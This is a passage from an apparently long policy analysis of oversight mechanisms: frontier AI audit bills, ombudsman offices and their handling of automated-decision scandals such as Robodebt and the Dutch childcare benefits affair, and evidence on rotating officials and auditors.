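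The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill, would require every large AI developer to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to hire an outside auditor each year to check that it follows the plan. The developer and the auditor could not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer could not make the fee depend on the result. The developer would have 30 days to publish the report and would have to justify any redactions. A developer could pass this kind of audit with a weak plan. If the plan says that the company will test once a year whether its models can help someone make biological weapons, and the company releases a new model every month, an auditor can truthfully report that it follows the plan.

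For very large developers, the bill therefore adds a federally licensed verification organisation to judge whether the plan and safeguards are good enough. It would report at least every six months, and the government would get each report at the same time as the company, so the company would have less chance to press for softer wording first. If the organisation decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office gives the penalty for defying such an order as up to $10 million per violation per day.

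The developer would still choose and pay its verifier. To offset this, the bill would require the government to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards. The verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the fault and proposed an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to act. X's first auditor lost the company as a client after criticising it. Under this rule, a verifier in the same position would have a business reason to put its criticism in writing.

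The verifier would apply a much weaker test, under which safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. There is no agreed way to compare, say, faster drug discovery with a small chance of a pandemic, and according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), there is little agreement even on what the main risks are. European auditors who faced a similarly open question fell back on checking documents. American verifiers may do the same unless the minimum requirements the bill tells the government to write are much more specific.

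The bill would also bar states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting requirements on developers for catastrophic risk. The summary from Trahan's office cites the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of its targets. Illinois's audit requirement could therefore end before anyone learned whether it worked.

#### Evaluators chosen by the state

The ASSURE Act would let the state of California choose the evaluators. Duflo and colleagues tested a similar arrangement in Gujarat, where a company could not drop an auditor for being honest. The act's strongest duties would apply to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research, and the evaluators would work inside those companies. Developers would also have to assess each frontier model before using it internally, and report serious incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if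 lives were at imminent risk. The bill is still early in the legislative process, and the FRONTIER Act would probably override much of it.

Another federal bill would rely mainly on the government's own testers. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes mandatory testing by the Department of Energy, with outside assessment where feasible. Releasing a model without complying would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day. Federal testing of models before release is currently voluntary.

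### Coverage, staff and access

Outsiders can spot a missing audit only if they know who must be audited. The Commission's list made it easy for KPMG to identify the shopping site Temu and the pornography site XNXX as having published no audit reports by December 2025. New York could get some of the same benefit by making every large employer declare whether it uses hiring software, including software the employer considers exempt. An employer that wanted to hide its software would then have to lie, which is easier to punish than interpreting a definition in its own favor. Developers would register themselves under the FRONTIER Act, but few companies spend a billion dollars on AI, and one would struggle to do so unnoticed.

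People still have to act on a list. By KPMG's count in January 2026, the Commission had sent 58 requests for information under the Digital Services Act, opened 15 investigations and concluded three. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American government body that assesses AI models, has a budget of $15 million, which Third Way's *Check Before Launch* calls too small for systematic work. Brundage and colleagues put the cost of an audit at the second of their four levels at $1 million or more, so the whole budget would buy at most 15. The FRONTIER Act would shift most of the cost of assessment to developers, but the government would still need experts to read the reports and tell good verifiers from bad ones.

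Access is the hardest of the three to guarantee in a statute. The FRONTIER Act entitles auditors and verifiers to all the information "reasonably necessary" for their work, but a developer could dispute what that includes. The developer could also require auditors to work on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. The bill does require verifiers to describe in their reports any material limit on what they could see. Zalando's auditor did something similar under the European rules in 2025 when it declined to give opinions for which it lacked evidence. A regulator can at least use such a report to decide which records to demand first.

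## Ombudsman offices and other complaint bodies

Ombudsman offices take complaints, make agencies open their files and publish what they find there, usually free of charge and without lawyers. A complainant can show them where to look, which auditors have to decide for themselves. For example, a woman who gets a letter demanding that she repay $5,000 in benefits she was entitled to can point to the error without any access to the agency's software.

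### From complaint to recommendation

Sweden created the first parliamentary ombudsman in its constitution of 1809, shortly after army officers had deposed the king. The crown already had a Chancellor of Justice to oversee the civil service. Parliament wanted its own overseer, and gained the right to elect one who could supervise judges and officials and prosecute those who broke the law. Denmark adopted the idea in the 1950s with more emphasis on criticism and persuasion, and New Zealand and Britain followed in the 1960s. Most ombudsman offices today can't overturn official decisions.

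A modern ombudsman usually asks people to complain to the agency first. If that fails, the office asks the agency for an explanation and for its documents, which the law normally requires it to hand over. The office then sends the agency a draft, considers its comments and publishes a finding with a recommended remedy. The agency may refuse the remedy, but it has to do so publicly, and the ombudsman can take the matter to parliament, where a minister may have to defend the refusal.

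Institutions often follow an ombudsman's recommendations even when these aren't binding. Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, handles complaints about the EU's institutions, which followed her office's proposals in 89% of cases and its suggestions in 78%, according to Brussels Signal's *Ombudsman calls for stronger transparency and accountability as EU complaints surge* (2026). But a clearer letter counts as much as a change of policy in these percentages, and an ombudsman who can only persuade has some reason to ask for what an institution will accept.

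Complaint bodies are well suited to harm that falls on many people in small amounts. Suppose a faulty system wrongly takes $300 from each of 50,000 people. Together they lose $15 million, but nobody will pay a lawyer $3,000 to recover $300. Filing a complaint takes only an hour. If one victim in 200 complains, the ombudsman gets 250 complaints about the same fault and can ask the agency about all 50,000 cases.

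The weakness of the method shows up in the same arithmetic:

expected complaints = N × k × r

The number of complaints an office receives is N × k × r, where N is the number of people harmed, k is the share who realise that something went wrong, and r is the share of those who complain. If 50,000 people are harmed, all of them notice and 0.5% of them complain, the office receives 50,000 × 1 × 0.005 = 250 complaints. If only one in 50 notices, it receives five, which will look like unrelated mistakes. AI tends to lower k, as with the asylum applicants in Britain and job applicants in New York who never learn that software was involved. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights heard evidence of the same problem across public and private services (*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, 2026).

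Many ombudsman offices can get round this because they have the power to start an inquiry without a complaint. The European Ombudsman's *Closing Note on the Strategic Initiative on how the European Commission decides* resulted from such an inquiry into the Commission's own use of AI. But an office with a small staff and a queue of complainants will not start these inquiries often.

### Robodebt

The victims of Australia's Robodebt scheme knew it had affected them because the government sent them debt notices. They complained in large numbers, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who covers federal agencies, investigated within months. The scheme then ran for another two and a half years.

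Australians on benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight. The Department of Human Services compared these reports with the annual income that employers had declared to the tax office, and in 2016 it automated most of the work. When the figures differed and the person did not explain why, the software spread the annual income evenly over the fortnights and recalculated the benefit.

Suppose a benefit of $500 a fortnight falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $200. A student earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and draws the full benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights. She reports everything correctly. The software would average her $26,000 in earnings over the whole year, giving $1,000 a fortnight. It would then calculate that she should have received only $100 a fortnight in benefits, and bill her for 13 × $400 = $5,200. She would owe nothing,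 but to prove it she might have to find payslips from years earlier.

The Ombudsman's report of April 2017 found that the letters were confusing and that early ones left out the phone number of the team that could help. The department accepted all eight recommendations. But the report also concluded that the debts were accurate on the information the department had at the time, which was true only in that the software had done its sums correctly. The report did not settle whether the law allowed averaging. Ministers and officials then cited it to defend the scheme, so the investigation probably made Robodebt harder to stop.

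A Royal Commission under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, explained in 2023 how this had happened. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law, had held internal legal advice since 2014 that averaging did not fit the legislation. During the Ombudsman's investigation, it supplied more favourable advice written in January 2017 and withheld the 2014 advice. Holmes found that the departments had misled the Ombudsman. When they commented on the draft report, they also suggested wording, some of which the office adopted. AI companies that comment on their auditors' drafts can try to influence the wording in the same way.

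The Ombudsman had legal power to demand documents in 2017. That power is less useful when only the agency knows which documents exist, and an office that expects cooperation may not think to ask whether the agency has another, undisclosed opinion. The office itself also chose to leave the question of legality open.

Individual appeals did not stop the scheme either. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, ruled that income averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and everyone else's debts remained in place. The government gave up only in November 2019, when it conceded a case that Deanna Amato had brought in the Federal Court. A judge later put the unlawful debts at more than A$1.7 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people.

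Holmes recommended that the law require department heads and staff to help the Ombudsman with investigations, and that the office keep a log of its dealings with the department it is investigating. The government accepted this, at least in principle, and later put a bill before Parliament. A duty to help would have made it riskier to withhold the 2014 advice, but it would not have made the office more willing to call the scheme unlawful.

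### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the ombudsman reached the right conclusion in 2017 and the government declined to act on it.

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards childcare costs. In the 2010s it pursued fraud so hard that it sometimes stopped payments to every family that used a suspect childminding agency. A parent who had left out a signature or failed to pay part of their contribution might have to repay a whole year's allowance, which could be tens of thousands of euros.

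The National Ombudsman, Reinier van Zutphen, examined how the authority had treated more than 200 families who used one agency in Eindhoven. His report of August 2017, *Geen powerplay maar fair play*, found that the authority had stopped paying them without enough evidence against each family, and had made them wait far too long for answers to their objections. He recommended an apology and compensation, but the government did not pay.

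The authority had a defence that an ombudsman could not easily overcome. The country's highest administrative court had repeatedly held that the law required full repayment, even for small mistakes, and did not change its position until October 2019. If Van Zutphen said the authority had behaved unfairly, it could cite those rulings. Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept asking questions, as did reporters at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL. In November 2019 a committee under a former justice minister, Piet Hein Donner, found that the authority had been biased against the Eindhoven parents and said they should get compensation. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021. Tens of thousands of parents turned out to be victims, and many waited years more for their money.

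The complaints also did not reveal the part an algorithm played in the scandal. The tax authority used a model that learned from past cases to give applications a risk score, and officials checked the high scorers by hand. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was Dutch. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that using this input was unlawful and discriminatory. Van Zutphen's report had not covered the model, since the Eindhoven families had come under suspicion through their childminding agency. Parents whom the model picked out could complain that their payments had stopped, but they had no way of knowing about the score, so somebody still had to trace the harm they reported back to its cause.

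### An algorithm that assessors cannot overrule

Australia's ombudsman soon faced another test. An older person who wants government-funded care at home first sees an assessor, who enters the answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool. The tool sorts people into funding levels with a rules-based algorithm, which does not learn from data, according to the national auditor's report *Aged Care Single Assessment System* (ANAO). A separate algorithm sets the person's place in the queue. Since the home-care system changed in November 2025, assessors have not been allowed to override either result, even when they consider it clinically wrong.

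Within months the aged care tool had attracted hundreds of complaints, and the Ombudsman began to investigate in April 2026. HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) reported that the office was examining the complaints but not the algorithm, which critics found absurd.

The report, released on 26 October, found that the department had administered the system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). It also found that public information did not adequately explain how an assessor's entries led to a result, and that without more openness the tool was a "technological black box". The department had also failed to comply with two of the Robodebt Royal Commission's recommendations. One was to give people a route to review, plain-language explanations and access to the business rules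 and algorithms. The other was to have a body that monitors and audits automated decisions.

Twenty days before the report appeared, the department published information about the algorithm that sets funding levels. The Ombudsman welcomed this but could not yet say whether outside experts could use it to reproduce a result. That is a sensible test for any such disclosure, because a description that nobody can run is hard to check against actual decisions.

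The critics' complaint about the scope was fair, since the office did not test whether the results were clinically correct or measure how often they were wrong. Figures in Aged Care Guide give some indication of how often. Of the requests for review it lists, reviewers affirmed the decision in 92 and varied or set it aside in 132, while people withdrew 215 and another 102 had no legal standing. Reviewers therefore changed 59% of the decisions they ruled on. Nobody has measured the error rate among all assessments, but it is probably much lower, because people with strong cases are more likely to ask for a review and see it through.

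The department replied that it had run 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023 and had used more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 to adjust the algorithm. Aged Care Guide reports that a Senate hearing was told the algorithm had never been trialled before launch. Both statements can be true, because the trials could have tested the questions without testing how the algorithm scored the answers. The Ombudsman noted that the trials had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

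A commentary in Aged Care Insite argues that the tool's errors compound because it combines 11 validated tests, each with its own error rate. If each test were right 95% of the time and the errors were independent, all 11 would be right for only about 57% of people (0.95^11). This figure overstates the problem, because most single errors would not change anyone's funding level and some would cancel out. The commentary's stronger objection is that no study has compared the tool's results with the services people went on to need.

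The department has a decent argument for not letting assessors overrule the tool. It says that money for aged care is limited and that a standard method shares it out consistently. If assessors could overrule the tool freely, two people with the same needs might get different amounts because one had a more generous assessor. The Ombudsman recommended letting officials substitute their own decision only if the result was clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. The second condition is weak, since more funding is in nearly everyone's best interests. Requiring written clinical reasons would help, and the department could see from a record of the overrides where its algorithm goes wrong.

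The government "noted" the recommendation, which in official language means it did not accept it. The aged care minister, Sam Rae, conceded that the system is sometimes wrong but refused a broad override, according to The Weekly Times' *Minister defends algorithm as watchdog finds unfair outcomes* (2026). A review route for exceptional circumstances is expected to open in January 2027, and an independent review of both algorithms is expected to report by mid-2027.

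The Senate had already passed an opposition bill to restore the override, and Rae then promised a human check of the government's own design, Egan (2026) reported in July in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*. The governing Labor party then moved to shut down debate on the bill, according to Aged Care Insite. In November a Senate committee called for an immediate change in the law (Yesil, 2026, *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*). The Ombudsman gave these senators better evidence and has at least avoided the mistake of 2017, when the office's report helped the government defend its system, but assessors still have to accept whatever the tool decides.

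### The European Ombudsman's AI cases

The European Ombudsman's recent AI cases concern the rules and records that surround a decision. Complaints to the Ombudsman rose by 54% in 2025, to 3,490, partly because chatbots now recommend the office (Agence Europe, *Complaints to European Ombudsman jump by 54% in 2025*, 2026).

#### Experts who may have used a chatbot

In October 2025 a company complained that the evaluation of its application for EU innovation funding had been unfair because outside experts had used AI tools in judging it. The European Ombudsman declined to investigate the evaluation itself, because the funding agency had given clear and reasonable explanations. But in February 2026 she opened an inquiry into the rules on evaluators' use of AI and how open the agency was about it (European Ombudsman, *How the European Innovation Council and SMEs Executive Agency (EISMEA)*, 2026).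 She wrote to the agency to ask how it had assessed the risks and to request its internal documents on the company's concerns (Anjinho, 2026).

The European Research Council, another EU funder, offers an example of such rules. The ERC Scientific Council's *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026) bars reviewers from using AI to assess a proposal's merit, or to summarise it instead of reading it in full. This applies even if the model runs on the reviewer's own computer and the proposal stays confidential. Reviewers may use AI to polish their prose, as long as they keep the proposal confidential.

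Such rules are difficult to enforce. If a reviewer breaks them at home, the funder has no trace of it, so neither the funder nor a rejected applicant can prove whether a chatbot read the proposal. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission to improve recording of AI use* (2026) reports that Anjinho asked the Commission on 30 October to keep better records. Records that depend on reviewers' honesty will miss the worst offenders, but those reviewers will have to lie in writing, and future complainants will have a document to request.

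#### Who writes the AI standards

The EU's AI Act describes what high-risk systems must achieve and leaves much of the technical detail to "harmonised standards". A company that follows an approved standard is presumed to comply with the law, so the people who write the standards have considerable influence over what the law requires in practice. Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write them through a joint committee of experts.

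Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, wanted to know who these experts worked for. The European Commission told the group that the department in charge held no documents showing the experts' affiliations, and that data protection and copyright prevented wider release of the committee's minutes. The group then complained that large technology companies dominated the process and that the Commission had not made the committee publish its members' affiliations or its minutes.

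Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, opened an inquiry in September 2025. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she asked the Commission 13 questions and requested to inspect a list of the committee's members and their employers. She also cited rulings by the EU's top court that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the Commission must monitor their development in detail. The Commission replied that seven of its officials followed the committee as observers, that about a dozen had reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, and that it could refuse to endorse a standard.

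The decision came on 25 November 2026, after 14 months. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), Anjinho found no maladministration but made suggestions on transparency. She accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standard-setters accountable, reviewed the substance of their work before approving it, and was trying to involve more of civil society.

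The finding may well be correct, because an ombudsman judges whether an institution did its job properly, and the Commission could show that it was paying attention. But the complainant was worried about conduct within CEN and CENELEC, over which Anjinho has no authority. She could only encourage the Commission to encourage them to be more open, which doesn't oblige anyone to publish the experts' affiliations.

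Other AI cases have also concerned the Commission's conduct. In October 2026 Anjinho closed an inquiry into the energy use of AI models by urging the Commission to meet the AI Act's aims on consumption data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026). In November her office listed a complaint from four civil society organisations alleging that the Commission's special envoy for industrial AI had a conflict of interest (European Ombudsman, *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations*, 2026). Few individual citizens would have thought to bring cases like these. Organised groups understand the procedures and have staff to write complaints, which helps bring obscure subjects to the ombudsman but also means that these groups largely choose the subjects.

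### Meta's Oversight Board

Companies can also set up complaint bodies. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, created the Oversight Board to review its decisions on what people may post. The Board began work in 2020 and now has 21 members. Someone who has lost an appeal inside the company can take the case to the Board, which chooses the cases it hears. By its own count, the Board had received more than a million appeals and published 20 decisions by the end of 2021.

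The Board can make binding decisions on individual posts, a power that public ombudsmen usually lack. A founding member gives an example in *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* (Just Security, 2026). Meta took down a video in which the Taiwanese authorities warned people about scams, and put it back when the Board overturned the decision. The Board's power comes from a promise by Meta, not from a statute. Its broader recommendations, such as changes to Meta's policies, do not bind the company, but a committee of the Board tracks what Meta does about them and publishes the results.

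Meta has announced plans to hand more of its moderation to AI, which makes this split matter more. Suppose a classifier misclassifies a Kenyan political joke and removes 10,000 posts. The Board can order Meta to restore the one it has reviewed, and Meta may restore identical ones. But the Board can only recommend retraining the classifier, and Meta can decline. A ruling on one post could at least guide human moderators in later cases, whereas a model will keep making the same mistake until Meta decides to change it.

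All the Board's money comes from a trust that only Meta funds. The founding member says that this has not compromised the Board's independence, and mentions having publicly attacked Meta's retreat from content moderation. That is some evidence, although a member is not a neutral witness. Meta also chose many of the first members, but the Board now recruits its own. The trust protects the Board if Meta is annoyed by one decision, but less so if Meta loses interest, because the trust will eventually need more money.

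The founding member wants an industry-wide fund to replace the single donor, and wants the Board to present its annual report to Meta's directors and make it available to shareholders. AI companies should have similar bodies, with binding powers and members the company does not choose, and these bodies should look for risks before anyone complains. Six years after the Board started, no other company has copied even the existing version, and the founding member calls it the only attempt at independent platform governance.

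### Proposals for an AI ombudsman

Someone in Britain who thinks an AI system has treated them unfairly has to work out which body to approach. If a bank's software refuses a loan, the applicant might go to the data protection regulator about the use of personal data or to the Financial Ombudsman Service about the bank's conduct. A worker with a complaint about hiring software might need an employment tribunal, and someone refused a benefit would need a different tribunal. Each body sees only a few cases, which may not be enough for it to notice that they all involve the same product.

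The Joint Committee on Human Rights took evidence on this for about a year, in ten public sessions and more than 70 written submissions. Its report of September 2026 found that many regulators deal with some AI harms but no single body coordinates them, so some people will get no redress. The committee wants an AI Bill, a new regulator, bans on the most dangerous uses and strong penalties. It also objects that big developers can pass liability on to the customers who deploy their systems, who are often less able to find or prevent a fault. Customers' limited knowledge can also hinder complaints, because an ombudsman who can question only the council that bought a system may find that the council doesn't know how it works.

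A regulator can use a complaint as a tip and fine the company without compensating the person who complained. In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, suggested that the government look into an AI ombudsman that would help people directly. The obvious model is the Financial Ombudsman Service, whose decisions bind the firm, up to a limit, if the customer accepts them. The industry funds it through a levy and case fees, so no single bank can cut off its money, as Meta could with its Oversight Board.

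The remit of an AI ombudsman would be hard to define. Robodebt used simple arithmetic and Australia's aged-care tool follows fixed rules, so an agency could argue that neither is AI. It would be better to define the remit by what happened to the person, so that it covered any decision that software made or substantially shaped. Even then, an office staffed by machine-learning experts might have missed the flaw in Robodebt, because it was in the scheme's legal basis and not its software. An expert in benefits law was more likely to spot it. A single point of contact would preserve that expertise by passing each complaint to the right specialist, and it would keep a shared record of which systems people complain about.

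A single office would still depend on people noticing the harm. Victoria Collins, a Liberal Democrat MP, argued in support of a paper published by Open Rights Group that individual members of the public must not bear the burden of identifying and challenging harmful systems. A law could require every decision letter to name the system involved, the main facts it relied on and the place to complain. Most people would ignore these notices, as officials would point out, but an ombudsman needs only a few hundred people to act on them.

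The paper also warns that even when a court rules against a system, the judgment can't fix the wider problems behind it. The Australian tribunal that cancelled one Robodebt debt and left the others in place is an extreme example. Unlike with paper files, once an ombudsman finds a fault in software, the agency can search its records for every decision with the same fault and recalculate them without waiting for each person to complain. Few agencies will volunteer to find thousands of people they owe money to, so the ombudsman would need the power to demand the search and publish how many people it finds.

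## Rotation of officials, auditors and suppliers

An inspector who deals with the same company for twenty years may come to like its managers or depend on its money. A rotation rule limits how long an inspector can stay with one company, whether or not anyone suspects the inspector, so it suits overseers who can't see much of what happens inside an institution. But the rule also removes honest people who know their jobs.

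### Why bribery depends on meeting again

A firm that bribes an official can't sue her if she takes the money and then decides the case on its merits. It can only stop paying, and that threat works only if both expect to deal with each other again.

In *Staff Rotation*, Abbink (1999) turned this problem into a laboratory game with an invented currency, the taler. If the official decides honestly, she and the firm get 36 talers each. If she favours the firm, it gets 56 and she gets 30, because justifying the decision to her superiors takes effort. The firm can offer her up to 9 talers beforehand. It pays a fee of 2 talers to make an offer, and an official who accepts receives three times the amount offered.

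Suppose the firm pays 6 talers. If the official returns the favour, the firm ends up with 56 − 2 − 6 = 48 and she gets 30 + 18 = 48, so both do better than if they had acted honestly. But once she has accepted the money, she would get more by deciding honestly: 36 + 18 = 54, which leaves the firm with 36 − 2 − 6 = 28. If the two will never meet again, she has no reason to return the favour, and a firm that realises this won't pay.

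Over ten rounds, the firm can pay the official each time on condition that she delivered the time before. Even if she cheats in the last round, the firm earns 9 × 48 + 28 = 460 talers and she earns 9 × 48 + 54 = 486, compared with 360 each for staying honest. Two perfectly calculating players who knew which round was the last would still never start bribing and delivering. The firm wouldn't pay in round ten because the official would cheat, so she would lose nothing by cheating in round nine, and so on back to round one. Real officials seldom know which case will be their last with a firm, and most people don't reason that far ahead.

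The game also gives a rough idea of how often officials would have to move. Cheating gains the official 6 talers now and costs her 12 in every later round. If δ is the chance of another round after each one, she can expect δ/(1 − δ) more rounds, and she keeps her side of the bargain as long as

12 × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 6, or δ ≥ 1/3

This threshold is easy to meet. An official who handles a firm's permits every month for five years will see the firm again after 59 of the 60 cases. In this model, a five-year limit would do little to stop regular bribes, though it would give the official and the firm less time to build trust.

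### Bribery in the laboratory

In 1998 the German federal government ordered regular rotation in posts exposed to corruption, without clear evidence that it worked. Abbink later tested rotation in Bonn with a bribery game. The 54 participants, mostly students, played 30 rounds and were randomly paired in each. He compared them with 18 pairs from an earlier experiment who had stayed together throughout. Each corrupt decision took 3 talers, the game's currency, from each of the 16 other players in the session, and each accepted bribe carried a 0.3% chance that both players would lose all their earnings. The instructions did not mention bribery.

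The average offer fell from 2.93 talers in fixed pairs to 1.65 with changing partners, and the share of rounds that ended in a corrupt decision fell from 43.3% to 14.3%. With changing partners, firms offered nothing in two-thirds of the rounds, and officials who received an offer were less likely to make a corrupt decision in return. Firms in fixed pairs had paid 3.43 talers more after a corrupt decision than after an honest one, which rewarded the official for cooperating. With changing partners, the difference was 1.20 talers, and the money usually went to a different official.

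Some officials still returned favours to strangers, which a purely selfish player would never do. Bribery also occurs in real one-off dealings, and Abbink cites cities that bribed their way to hosting the Olympic Games. The experiment also tested rotation under the most favourable conditions, because players could not recognise one another, whereas a real firm can learn the new official's name and ask around about her.

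Later experiments support rotation's effect on officials more clearly than its effect on firms. Bühren (2020), in *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, found that when rotation paired officials with strangers, those in both countries more often took a bribe and gave nothing in return. German players acting as firms expected this and offered fewer and smaller bribes. Fišar, Krčál and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Staff-rotation in Public Administration on the Decision to Bribe*, found that rotation made officials who had committed themselves to returning favours accept fewer bribes, but just as many firms offered bribes.

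Good field evidence on rotation is scarce because, according to Abbink, nobody can reliably measure bribery before and after a change, and governments tend to introduce rotation after a scandal, when everyone is being more careful anyway. Customs services still use rotation. U4, an anti-corruption research centre, describes administrations that move officers between customs offices at regular intervals, and cites estimates that some developing countries lose 30% or more of their customs revenue to corruption.

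Rotation also gives power to whoever decides the postings. Zeng's *Cadre Rotation and Campaign Mobilization in China's Anticorruption Enforcement* treats the Chinese state's regular transfers of senior officials as a routine way for the centre to control its agents. A superior who can transfer officials at will can transfer one who asks awkward questions. A term fixed by law makes such transfers harder.

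### Changing the partner or the whole firm

Company audits offer better field evidence, because companies publish their accounts and regulators inspect the auditors' work. Regulators can require either a new audit firm or a new partner (the senior accountant who leads the audit).

| Rule | Who must leave | Longest term | Time away |
|---|---|---|---|
| US rules under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Lead and review partners | 5 years | 5 years |
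| EU Regulation 537/2014, partners | Key audit partners | 7 years | 3 years |
| EU Regulation 537/2014, firms | The audit firm | 10 years, or up to 20 after a public tender and 24 with a joint audit | 4 years |

The American rule tightened an older one after Enron collapsed. *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2017) studied its effects using confidential data from the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), on 3,333 companies and 3,852 changes of partner between 2008 and 2014. If partners grew too friendly with their clients, audits should have been worse in a partner's fifth year than in the first.

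Gipper and colleagues found almost no sign of this. One of their measures was accruals, which are amounts a company books before any cash moves and can estimate in its own favor. Their tests could have detected a change as small as 0.07% of a company's assets for each year of a partner's term. Companies did announce more corrections to past accounts in the two years after a change of partner, but this was the only measure that suggested new partners caught what their predecessors had missed.

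Rotation may still be useful. Every partner in the study worked under a five-year limit, which may have been short enough to prevent a decline in audit quality. Audit firms also moved some partners before they reached the limit. When there was no apparent reason such as retirement or promotion, these moves tended to follow audits with more corrections and more faults found by inspectors, so firms may already replace partners who do poor work.

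A new partner costs the audit firm money because hours rise and fees fall in the first year. Both trends reverse over the rest of the term. At large companies, the incoming partner seems to shadow the outgoing one during the final year, which preserves knowledge but may also pass on bad habits. In the 431 cases where a company changed its audit firm, hours rose and fees fell by more than when only the partner changed, and inspectors were more likely to find faults in the first year. Companies in trouble may be more likely to change firms, so the switch may not have caused all of these differences.

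#### The American proposal

In August 2011 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board asked for comments on requiring companies to change audit firms. In *Issuance of a Concept Release on Auditor Independence and Audit Firm Rotation*, the board's chairman, Doty (2011), described rotation as a "counterweight" to the conflict that arises when clients pay their auditors.

Suppose a client pays its auditor $1 million a year. An auditor that hopes to stay for twenty years risks losing $19 million in future fees if it angers the client in the first year. With a ten-year limit, it risks losing $9 million in the first year and nothing in the tenth. The limit therefore strengthens the auditor's independence most near the end of the term, when the auditor and the managers know each other best. An auditor that hopes to sell the client consulting services afterwards may still want to please it.

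More than 684 letters arrived, about 24% of them signed by companies' chief financial officers, according to the magazine CFO. One of them, Daniel Cancelmi of Tenet Healthcare, argued that partner rotation already provided nearly all the benefit of firm rotation at a lower cost. Opponents could also cite a 2003 Government Accountability Office report, which concluded, according to the Journal of Accountancy, that firm rotation might not be the most efficient way to make auditors independent. The House of Representatives voted 321 to 62 for a bill against mandatory firm rotation, and the American Institute of CPAs, the accountants' professional body, welcomed the vote. WilmerHale's *PCAOB Ends Mandatory Rotation Project* reports that Doty confirmed the end of the project at a meeting in February 2014.

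#### Europe's experience

The European Union went ahead in the same year. The Dutch had already planned a stricter limit of eight years, so many Dutch companies changed auditors early. *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation for Listed Companies* (de Jong, Hijink and in ’t Veld, 2020) examined these companies' annual reports for 2012 to 2016 and surveyed people affected by the change. Errors were more likely in a new firm's first audit. Firms also gave discounts to win large, prestigious clients, which may have left less money for careful work. Even so, most groups surveyed, including auditors, now supported rotation.

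The EU also hoped smaller firms would win some of the business. In 2011 the four largest accounting firms had over 85% of the market in most member states. De Jong and colleagues found that the reform had not yet met its goals. Large companies often have few other firms to choose from.

Federsel (2024), in *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations*, studied the "key audit matters" in 6,103 yearly reports from 29 countries. European auditors must publish these matters, which are the subjects that needed most of their attention. The subjects changed considerably when a company changed audit firms and very little when it changed only the partner. Federsel suggests that a firm's standard methods limit what a new partner can do.

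Choosing new subjects doesn't make an audit better, and research on whether rotation improves audit quality is mixed. Federsel cites an Italian study in which only a change of partner improved audits, and a South African study in which only a change of firm altered the published subjects. Austria, the Czech Republic and Spain tried compulsory firm rotation earlier and soon abandoned it.

The ten-year limit on an auditor's service in Article 37 of the Digital Services Act won't force any large platform to change auditors until the 2030s. A minimum term would have better protected X's first auditor, which lost its client after one critical report. The EU's rules for auditing company accounts set a minimum term of only one year, although the Commission had argued for at least five in its assessment.

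### Cooling-off periods for AI auditors

An AI evaluator who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to judge it leniently, and one who recently left it may be assessing former colleagues or even her own work. Brundage and colleagues therefore want a cooling-off period, a compulsory wait before someone can move between an auditor and a company it audits. They also propose public registers of auditors' interests and a ban on lead auditors owning shares in the companies they audit.

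But few people can do this work. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised evaluators and government institutes employed only a few hundred people full time on frontier AI safety in January 2026. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research, another non-profit, had 15 to 20. Requiring everyone who had recently left a developer to wait two years would exclude many of the people who know most about its systems.

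Brundage and colleagues suggest letting recent employees work as subcontractors on narrow technical questions while someone else leads the audit. They acknowledge that the lead auditor could then be a front for a subcontractor who does all the real work. Making lead auditors sign their findings, which has improved financial audits, might discourage this.

Fixed terms for whole audit organisations would be harder to introduce. With five leading developers and three capable auditors, a five-year limit would mostly move the same auditors around the same companies. Each move would also give another organisation access to a developer's secrets. For now, it would be more practical to keep the organisation and rotate the person in charge of the audit, although Federsel's results suggest that this has less effect than changing the organisation.

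The small market also makes auditors dependent on their clients. Financial auditors commonly treat a client that supplies 10% or 15% of their fees as a threat to their independence. An AI auditor with five equal clients would get 20% of its fees from each, and Brundage and colleagues think the threshold for AI auditors may have to be higher.

### When the official leaves and the system stays

None of these experiments or audit studies involved an AI system, and there is little direct evidence on rotation where AI is involved. The argument has to rely on bribery games, company accounts and general knowledge of how offices work.

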